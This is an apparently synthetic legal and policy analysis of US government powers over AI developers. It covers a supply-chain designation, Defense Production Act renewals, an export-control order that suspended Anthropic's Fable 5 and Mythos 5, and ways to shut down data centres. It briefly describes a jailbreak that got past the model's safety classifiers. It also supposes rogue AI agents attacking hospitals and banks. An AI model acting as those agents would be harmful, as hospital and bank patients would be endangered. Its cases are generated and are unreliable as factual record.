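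Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Henderson's account of the law's purpose is persuasive, but the words "any person" make it hard to limit the statute to foreign adversaries. The majority's reasoning is weaker in its step from openly refusing a use to manipulating a product. Unlike a saboteur, a supplier that states its limits in the contract gives the buyer the chance to choose another supplier.

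The different definitions may explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes, but they do not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. If the litigation continues, a higher court may have to choose between these accounts of the government's motive.

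By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the FASCSA designation remained in force. Anthropic's win in California had therefore not freed defence contractors to use Claude on Pentagon work. They still had to search their systems for direct and indirect uses of Claude, certify the results when asked, and remove it where ordered. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology industry association, criticised the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

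The designation applies only to government purchasing and the work that contractors do under it. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else, so an official who wanted to stop a training run or a public release would need another power, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5. But an exclusion can take effect quickly, without a declaration of emergency, and can cost a company much more than the contract in dispute. The 2024 survey omitted this power, perhaps because its purpose was to find ways to make developers more careful and nobody expected the government to use a security law against a developer's own restrictions.

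### An expiry date that moved three times

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for several years and recently for weeks. An inventory compiled in July 2024 would have given 30 September 2025 as the expiry date. What happened next shows how quickly that entry would have aged:

| Date of change | Status of the DPA's temporary powers |
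|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 2025 | Restored until 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Extended to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Extended to 11 December 2026 |

The powers therefore survived September 2026, but only for 72 more days. The extension is a single sentence, between provisions on food aid and chemical fees, in a long spending bill that the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) does not mention the DPA. A researcher who searched only for bills with "Defense Production Act" in the title would have missed the renewal and wrongly recorded the powers as expired. Rozenshtein's article correctly stated in February that the DPA ran through September 2026, but anyone who repeated that date in October would have been wrong.

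Some DPA powers survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including section 708 on voluntary agreements, section 721 on foreign investment, and section 707, which protects companies from liability when they break other commitments to obey a DPA order. During the lapse of October and November 2025, AI developers could still have sought antitrust protection under section 708 for a joint pause, but the Pentagon could not have used Title I to threaten one of them.

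Section 705 is harder to classify because it is not among the four permanent sections, but its text lets the president collect information while the DPA is in effect and for two years afterwards. A developer that received a demand during a lapse could argue that the two-year clause had expired along with the other non-permanent sections. The government would reply that Congress must have intended the clause to have some effect. Listing a single expiry date for the whole DPA would obscure both the permanent sections and this dispute over section 705.

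On 30 November, eleven days before the deadline, Congress had not agreed on the next spending bill. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another short extension of government funding appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. Congress would probably extend the DPA in the same bill, as it did in September, but the extension would not be automatic. The DPA's temporary powers have lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

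Two amendments to the annual defence bill, both proposed in June 2026, would have made longer-lasting changes to the Defense Production Act. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed moving the expiry date to 30 September 2031. The other, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would have stopped a president from using Title I to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The bill had stalled in the Senate by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If Congress eventually adopts such a limit along with a renewal, whoever updates the inventory will have to check the text of Title I as well as its expiry date.

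## The export-control order that stopped Claude Fable 5

Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is permanent, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used ECRA to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials had applied export law to AI chips for years, but had never used it to control who could use a model.

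### How export control works

ECRA gives the Commerce Department authority over items with both civil and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, make or use a product. BIS puts the most sensitive items on a control list and gives each one a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and how the buyer plans to use it. BIS handles licence applications, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review them. An item that is not on the list can still need a licence if it is going to a restricted user, such as certain foreign military intelligence services.

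Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For an individual, "foreign person" generally means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so an engineer on a work visa usually counts. In export law, "release" means revealing the technology itself to someone, which is narrower than its meaning in the AI industry. It is not obvious that letting people use a chatbot does that.

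The regulations exempt information and software that the public can already obtain (section 734.7), so model weights posted for anyone to download are usually exempt. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the control list, except those of openly published models, and capped chip exports to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, finds it ironic that open models have escaped these controls because nobody can contain them after publication. A model that stays on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw than one that has been published.

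### Letters to one company

BIS usually changes the rules for every exporter at once by amending the regulations. It can also write to a single company to require a licence for particular exports, starting immediately. Several sections of the EAR, each addressing a particular danger, allow these "is informed" letters. Rules on nuclear exports used nearly the same wording before ECRA, when BIS was still called the Bureau of Export Administration.

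The best-known precedent in AI is the letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Nvidia in August 2022 about chips for China and Russia. In October 2022, BIS followed it with a public rule that controlled advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and items meant for supercomputers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes it as common for a private letter to be followed by a broader public restriction. BIS sent Nvidia more letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

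The letter gives BIS time to write the rule. Without it, a seller who learned that a rule was coming could ship as much as possible before the rule took effect. Nvidia's case was legally simple because chips are physical objects that cross a border, and the letter named the chips and the two countries.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way past the classifiers,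 and the government learned of their report.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. IAPP quotes an unnamed official who told Politico that the government had imposed the controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with the company for hours to cooperate. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites Politico's description of a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The trick was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its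 flaws.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and addressed it to Dario Amodei. Anthropic had to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

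HSF Kramer and Gizmodo report that Anthropic had ninety minutes or less to comply. Anthropic's posts give no deadline and describe the order as taking effect immediately. The difference hardly mattered in practice, because Anthropic could not have built a nationality check for its users in ninety minutes.

The order formally left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It disabled both models for all users within hours. The risk of prosecution if foreign users got through was reason enough for a total shutdown. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible.

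Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that the discussions had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because its users were a short list of known organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

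A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls entirely. Lutnick sent it to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable became available again on 1 July.

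By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) took a similar view. Neither side has published a standard that other developers could use to judge how weak a safeguard has to be before BIS sends a letter.

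### The provisions Lutnick cited

For four days, outsiders could only guess at the order's legal basis, because the government had not published the letter. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay confirm, though some press reports mention only one. The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of ECRA on emerging technologies. The second is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a section of the EAR on foreign military intelligence. The provisions differ in what triggers them and in their weaknesses.

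Section 4817(b)(1) allows "interim controls" on emerging and foundational technologies, including, according to the text on GovInfo, informing a person that a licence is required. Congress therefore expressly approved the use of letters. But the paragraph covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* sets out that subsection, which requires the president to run an interagency process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The process must include a public comment period.

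On the most natural reading, "interim" means that BIS has not yet written a full regulation, and officials must still identify the technology before controlling it. The government could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for that process, and the word does suggest that Congress wanted a quick option. Still, if the government never put models like Fable 5 through the process, this legal ground looks weak.

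Section 744.22(b) applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used by, or diverted to, a military-intelligence user in certain countries. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes, these are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. The section covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need to put Fable 5 on the control list first. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He described no evidence for this, and Gizmodo notes that he did not mention cybersecurity.

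Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the stated risk some factual basis. But Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world. The government might reply that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account from Canada. That reply has some force for anonymous customers, but very little for a Canadian engineer who works for Anthropic and whose identity the company knows. Two weeks after the order, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5.

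### What a foreign user receives

Both provisions concern exports, re-exports and transfers, so the government also has to show that one of these took place. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. He published the article on 15 June, a day before the letter became public, and correctly inferred that Commerce was relying on the EAR.

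| What counts as exported | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| The model's answers | Foreign users whose answers help them make or use a controlled item | Lutnick's letter named two models, and no answers or controlled items |
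| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

Export-control law fits the weights best, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. A control on weights alone would not have affected customers, since the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. It would have applied mainly to the company's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been best able to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warns that, in the longer term, it could deprive American developers of the foreign talent they rely on.

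His argument about answers is more inventive. Technology includes information necessary for the "development" or "use" of an item that the EAR covers, and some software for attacking computers is such an item. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building an attack tool, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology. This argument would avoid the question of whether anyone has released the model, because the user clearly receives the answer.

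The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick never relied on this theory. His letter did not mention the model's answers or identify the controlled items those answers might help someone make. Mayer Brown notes the same omission and adds that the EAR use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Even if a particular answer is controlled, the letter applied to every answer, including recipes and translations.

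Rozenshtein thinks only one argument could justify a ban that broad. If Anthropic's filters do not reliably stop dangerous answers, the government might have to block all foreign use as a precaution. The order's legality would then depend partly on how reliable the filters are, which the two sides disputed. He called the framework "at least facially plausible", in contrast to the supply-chain designation, which he considered legally dubious.

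The government most needed the third theory, that access itself is an export, but the evidence against it is considerable. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely rely on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Fable users type questions and get replies without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

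The Harvard essay anticipates a reply based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy of its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so the government could say that access eventually gives the technology away. The essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If handing over the program itself is not a deemed export, it is hard to see how answering questions could be.

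The comparison applies only inside the United States, because the exclusion is part of the deemed-export rule and sending object code abroad can still be an export. For a user in Paris, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent the model there, although it sent only text. Distillation also requires so many questions that a provider can look for the pattern, so fear of distillation would be a better reason to limit suspicious accounts than to ban a single question from a foreign student.

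Congress has been considering a bill to close this gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export control to foreign remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. Courts treat such evidence cautiously, since one chamber may pass a bill merely to remove a doubt, and a vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions are more damaging to the government, because BIS has told companies one thing for more than a decade and, after *Loper Bright*, will find it hard to persuade judges of the opposite.

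On the published evidence, the order probably had a sound legal basis for restricting the model's weights, an arguable one for restricting some of its answers and a weak one for restricting access to it. The order could therefore have been lawful as applied to a copy of the weights being sent to Moscow but unlawful as applied to nearly everyone who lost the use of Fable.

The Harvard essay also considers whether another power would have worked better. BIS could have classified the models on the control list, but the Trump administration had abandoned the rule that created an entry for model weights. The Treasury uses IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it has more experience of controlling services. But it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a holding category on the control list, numbered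 0Y521, and publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its own models.

### Free speech, code and weights

The free-speech limits on export control come mainly from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him that he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that his source code was speech, because programmers read code to exchange ideas. They also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.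 In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but left the government more room to regulate what the code does.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. The judges in the encryption cases stressed that people could read the code, so a licence requirement for publishing weights would raise a question that those cases left open. The government would stress that weights are useful mainly because a machine can run them, while a developer could argue that researchers study published weights to learn how models work.

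Fable 5 raised a different free-speech question because Anthropic had not published its weights. Users lost the ability to exchange text with the model. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable and sued the government in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). Its complaint argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which an amendment to IEEPA protects from control. That argument faces an obstacle because Lutnick had relied on ECRA rather than IEEPA. Legion also claims that the order exceeds what ECRA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

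The nearest equivalent in the EAR is the exemption for published material, which, according to the Harvard essay, might have offered Anthropic a way out. That seems optimistic, because the exemption is for software that the public can obtain. Anyone could pay to use Fable, but nobody outside Anthropic could obtain a copy of it.

A constitutional claim would have been stronger on procedure. Lutnick required Anthropic to get permission before supplying text to a very large class of people, without saying what standard he would apply or when he would decide. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to much the same features. The government would answer that it was controlling a tool for breaking into computers, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. But foreigners living in the United States do have those rights, as do the American users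 who lost access. Officials could say that Anthropic chose to cut off the Americans, though they knew or should have known that it could not separate American users from foreign ones in an evening.

Anthropic might also have claimed retaliation, as it did successfully in California over the supply-chain designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the order came just after an outside report of a real flaw, which makes retaliation harder to prove. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A week after Legion asked a judge to strike down the restriction, Lutnick withdrew it, so the case may never settle whether using a model is an export.

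### No second signature

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. An "is informed" letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing. The Commerce Department can therefore act alone to restrict a model with hundreds of millions of users, even though those three departments may examine an application to ship a single machine tool.

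His answer also weakens one of the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817 depends on an interagency process for identifying technologies, and the official in charge says that other departments did not have to review the order. The government could still argue that it had identified the technology separately, or rely on section 744.22(b), which requires no such process.

Members of Congress asked Kessler whether a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order. Kessler would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns, but he insisted that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done that evaluation, he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers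 may have reached that view only after 12 June, and Anthropic is an interested party. Even so, its account, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the original safeguards as too weak.

Four House members, two from each party, had already put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic and who could restore access. They also asked whether the department had completed the interagency process and public notice before treating the models as emerging technology. (They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for that duty, but the comment period is in § 4817(a)(2)(C).)

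On 3 August, five senators wrote to six senior officials to ask which legal authorities the administration intends to use next time and how a company can rebut the evidence against it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). One of their nine questions was what law authorises officials to request changes informally while an export control is in prospect, and how officials record those requests. An inventory of powers would normally miss such requests, because no statute needs to mention them.

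That question has become more important since the order. According to S&P Global, when Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that the industry had now seen that BIS can restrict who gets a model. He was referring to companies that decline the voluntary pre-release review President Trump had set up ten days before the order. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) calls the result a licensing system in disguise. He thinks it lacks even the published reasons and the right of appeal that drug companies get from the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is fair on procedure, but a licensing system would examine every developer, and BIS is publicly known to have sent only one such letter to a model developer.

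Courts have less power to review export-control decisions than most other agency decisions, because ECRA exempts them from the general statute on agency rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic's main complaint, that officials had misjudged how dangerous a jailbreak was, would not normally be enough.

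A Cato Institute commentary complains that nobody saw the order coming, but concedes that some scholars had warned that export law might be used this way. The 2024 survey by the Institute for Law and AI had listed the EAR among the powers that could apply to a model's release and rated further use as likely. A developer could easily have found the power, but could not have worked out from the survey that BIS would apply it to ordinary customers, or that a report about a single jailbreak would be enough to trigger it.

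### Speed and error

The letter took effect three days after the launch. A new regulation would normally have taken far longer, and a criminal who has found a real way past a model's safeguards can do a great deal of damage in a week. If officials believed that Fable could produce working cyberweapons for anyone who knew how to bypass its safeguards, waiting for public comments would have been irresponsible. The officials also said they had first asked the company to act voluntarily.

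The published evidence suggests that the government overestimated the danger. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Several less capable models also found the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic had an interest in publishing such results, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report can check the claim. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its own evaluation, and it may have feared that the technique would work on more harmful tasks than the ones Amazon tried. That would have been a reason to investigate quickly, but less clearly a reason to keep Fable offline for eighteen days.

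The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but organisations that had nothing to do with the jailbreak lost access for two weeks to Mythos 5, which they had been using to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The senators add that foreign customers may switch to Chinese models if Washington can remove an American one without notice. They cite the share price of a Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons, but a company planning to build a product on an American model would reasonably consider the risk of suddenly losing access to it.

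Much of this harm came from how long the order lasted. Lutnick's letter had no end date. If it had been set to expire after a week unless other departments reviewed the evidence and agreed to extend it, Fable would have gone offline just as fast, but a mistaken judgment would have done less harm.

Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not identify which users were American. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer with a working nationality check that received the same order could block foreigners and keep serving everyone else, and BIS would have no obvious way to prevent that.

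## Powers to close or seize a data centre

Anthropic itself switched off two models in response to the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. In another emergency, officials might have to stop machines whose operators cannot or will not stop them. Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are breaking into the networks of hospitals and banks from a data centre in Texas. An American company owns the building and the servers, and a customer rents the servers to run the agents. Officials want to stop the agents within hours and keep a record of what the agents did.

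The law treats this case differently depending on the customer's nationality and whether the data centre's owner is willing to help. The customer may be American, and the owner may be willing or unwilling, perhaps because hundreds of other customers would lose service. Or the customer may be a foreign company, and the owner may act only on a binding order.

Asad Ramzanali told a Senate committee that data centres depend on electricity, water for cooling and fibre-optic connections (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Officials can therefore target either the servers themselves or something they need.

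### When the owner cooperates

A willing owner can suspend the customer's account or cut power to the rented servers. Hosting contracts usually forbid customers to attack other people's systems, so the owner would rarely breach the contract by doing this. It requires no official order and could take the agents offline in minutes.

Handing over the evidence is harder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give the contents of customers' communications to the government voluntarily. It makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This exception would probably cover an attack on a hospital but not one on a bank. A cautious owner might therefore turn the servers off at once and ask the FBI to get a warrant for the data.

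Agreement also depends on the owner being able to find and stop the right machines. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Lieu (2026) introduced in July, would require some companies to maintain that ability.

### Section 606(c) and the navigational aid

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close certain equipment without a judge's approval, even if there is no foreign connection. The president must consider the closure necessary for national security or defence, and must either have proclaimed a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, or be acting to preserve American neutrality.

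The difficulty is in the description of the equipment. According to the text on GovInfo, the president may close "any station for radio communication". He may also close any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz) and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". A server fits the radiation part of this description. All working computers give off some radiation because their circuits switch currents on and off, and data-centre processors do this a few billion times a second, or at a few gigahertz.

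It fits the part about navigation much less well, because the faint radiation that leaks from a server is no use for navigating. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests considering what the computer can do instead of what it emits. If an AI system can help people navigate, the machines that run it might count as navigational aids. Nearly every AI data centre would then qualify, since a general-purpose model can plan a route.

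This reading is ingenious but probably wrong. Congress clarified the subsection in 1951 to deal with radio facilities that an enemy might use for navigation. A bomber crew can steer towards a radio transmitter, and the frequency range makes sense only if the radiation itself guides them. After *Loper Bright*, it would be hard to persuade a judge that the subsection covers a chatbot because it gives directions.

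Subsection (d) of the same section covers "any facility or station for wire communication", which presumably includes fibre. A president could use it to close the centre's internet connections and isolate the agents while leaving the servers alone, but must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Brookings' 2020 commentary *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?* omits this requirement and describes a national security interest as enough.

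Even in wartime, the power may not allow targeted orders. Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* quotes a Senate committee's report on a 2010 cybersecurity bill. The committee believed that the president could take over wire communications and shut down a network. It doubted that he could order a narrower measure, such as blocking one malicious signature, or instruct a company outside the communications sector to protect its own systems. A data centre's owner may well be such a company. The president could then order an internet provider to cut off the whole building but could not order the owner to turn off one customer's servers.

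An order under section 606 could take effect within a day. The president signs the proclamation and makes the necessary findings, and a 2012 executive order then passes the power to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Communications Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out. JURIST also describes the power as free of congressional oversight, which is slightly overstated because Congress can still vote to end an emergency.

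An owner that refused to comply would sue in a federal district court and argue that its servers are not covered devices. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is trivial for the owner of a large data centre. Individuals, including the company's managers, can go to prison for a year, or for twenty years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

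*Existing Authorities* rates the use of section 606(c) on AI as unlikely because of doubts about the courts and the lack of any past use. However, President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Truman cited section 606 when he revoked it in 1947. An inventory should record that presidents have used this power over radio, but not over computers.

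The power's history also makes it politically difficult to use. Opderbeck writes that President Wilson used an earlier radio law to put all American radio stations under the Navy in the First World War, and he wants Congress to define and limit what section 606 allows. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law connects the section to debates over an internet "kill switch" like the one Egypt's government used against protesters in 2011. A president who closed one data centre under section 606 would have to persuade people that he did not mean to close others.

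### IEEPA and the foreign customer

The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA; U.S. Congress, 1977) suits the case of a foreign customer much better. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president's main power then covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

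An American customer fails both tests. Some of the agents' victims may be abroad, but the threat comes from Texas. The act covers "any interest" in property, so a foreign investor's shares in the data centre might count, but they would not make the threat foreign.

If the customer is foreign, its account, stored data and right to use the servers are plausible targets. The president can prohibit the owner from dealing with the customer. Since 2001 he has also been able to block property during an investigation, so officials could cut the customer off before establishing exactly what had happened. The president might not need to declare a new emergency. President Obama declared one in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity directed from abroad, and a later president could rely on it as long as it had been renewed. The Treasury, which administers most sanctions under the act, could block the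 customer's property the same day.

The owner would have good reason to obey. Wilful violators face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from lawsuits, so the customer could not sue it for breaking the rental contract. Section 606 offers no comparable protection for closing a server.

Blocking freezes property but does not change who owns it. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must belong to a foreign party that he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Officials could argue that a large cyberattack counts as such an attack. Even if they were right, they could take the customer's property but not the American owner's servers.

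The customer or the owner could challenge a blocking order in federal court. The challenger's lawyers might not see all the evidence, because the government may show classified material to the judge in private.

#### Information that the president cannot block

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 for things like books, films and records, and rewrote it in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. Congress still excluded some export-controlled material and material covered by the espionage laws.

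A foreign customer could argue that the text its agents send home is information, and that switching off the servers would indirectly block it. It could argue the same about the model's weights, whose status *Existing Authorities* regards as unsettled. The government has a better answer here than it would for an ordinary chatbot, because it would be prohibiting the rental of computing power, which is a service, to stop break-ins at American hospitals. Officials could strengthen that position by letting the customer retrieve its documents once somebody had checked them for malicious code.

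#### Finding out who the customer is

To use IEEPA, an official has to know that the customer is foreign. But a cloud company may have only the customer's email address and payment card details, and a foreign attacker has good reason to use an American name.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign customers of American cloud services, based on IEEPA and two executive orders (Department of Commerce, 2024). Executive Order 13984 called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers each to have a written programme for identifying customers. It would also have let the department bar particular foreign persons, or customers in particular countries, from American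 cloud services, according to National Law Review.

That last power would suit the example well, because Commerce could cut off one customer and leave the rest of the data centre running. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in a copy from March 2025. Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the earlier order, so a later administration could finalise them without reviving the reporting duty.

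Until a rule like this takes effect, officials may spend the first hours of an attack finding out whether IEEPA applies. The act lets the president demand records about foreign property, but a provider that never asked for a customer's nationality may have no record of it to hand over.

### What the tariff ruling changes

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that this power did not include taxing imports.

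The ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for an order against a foreign customer. Roberts described the act's nine verbs, which include "block", "compel" and "prohibit", as actions a president might take against foreign actors or against Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An order to stop renting servers to a foreign company fits that description, but an order to close the whole centre, including servers rented to Americans, fits it poorly even if one tenant is foreign.

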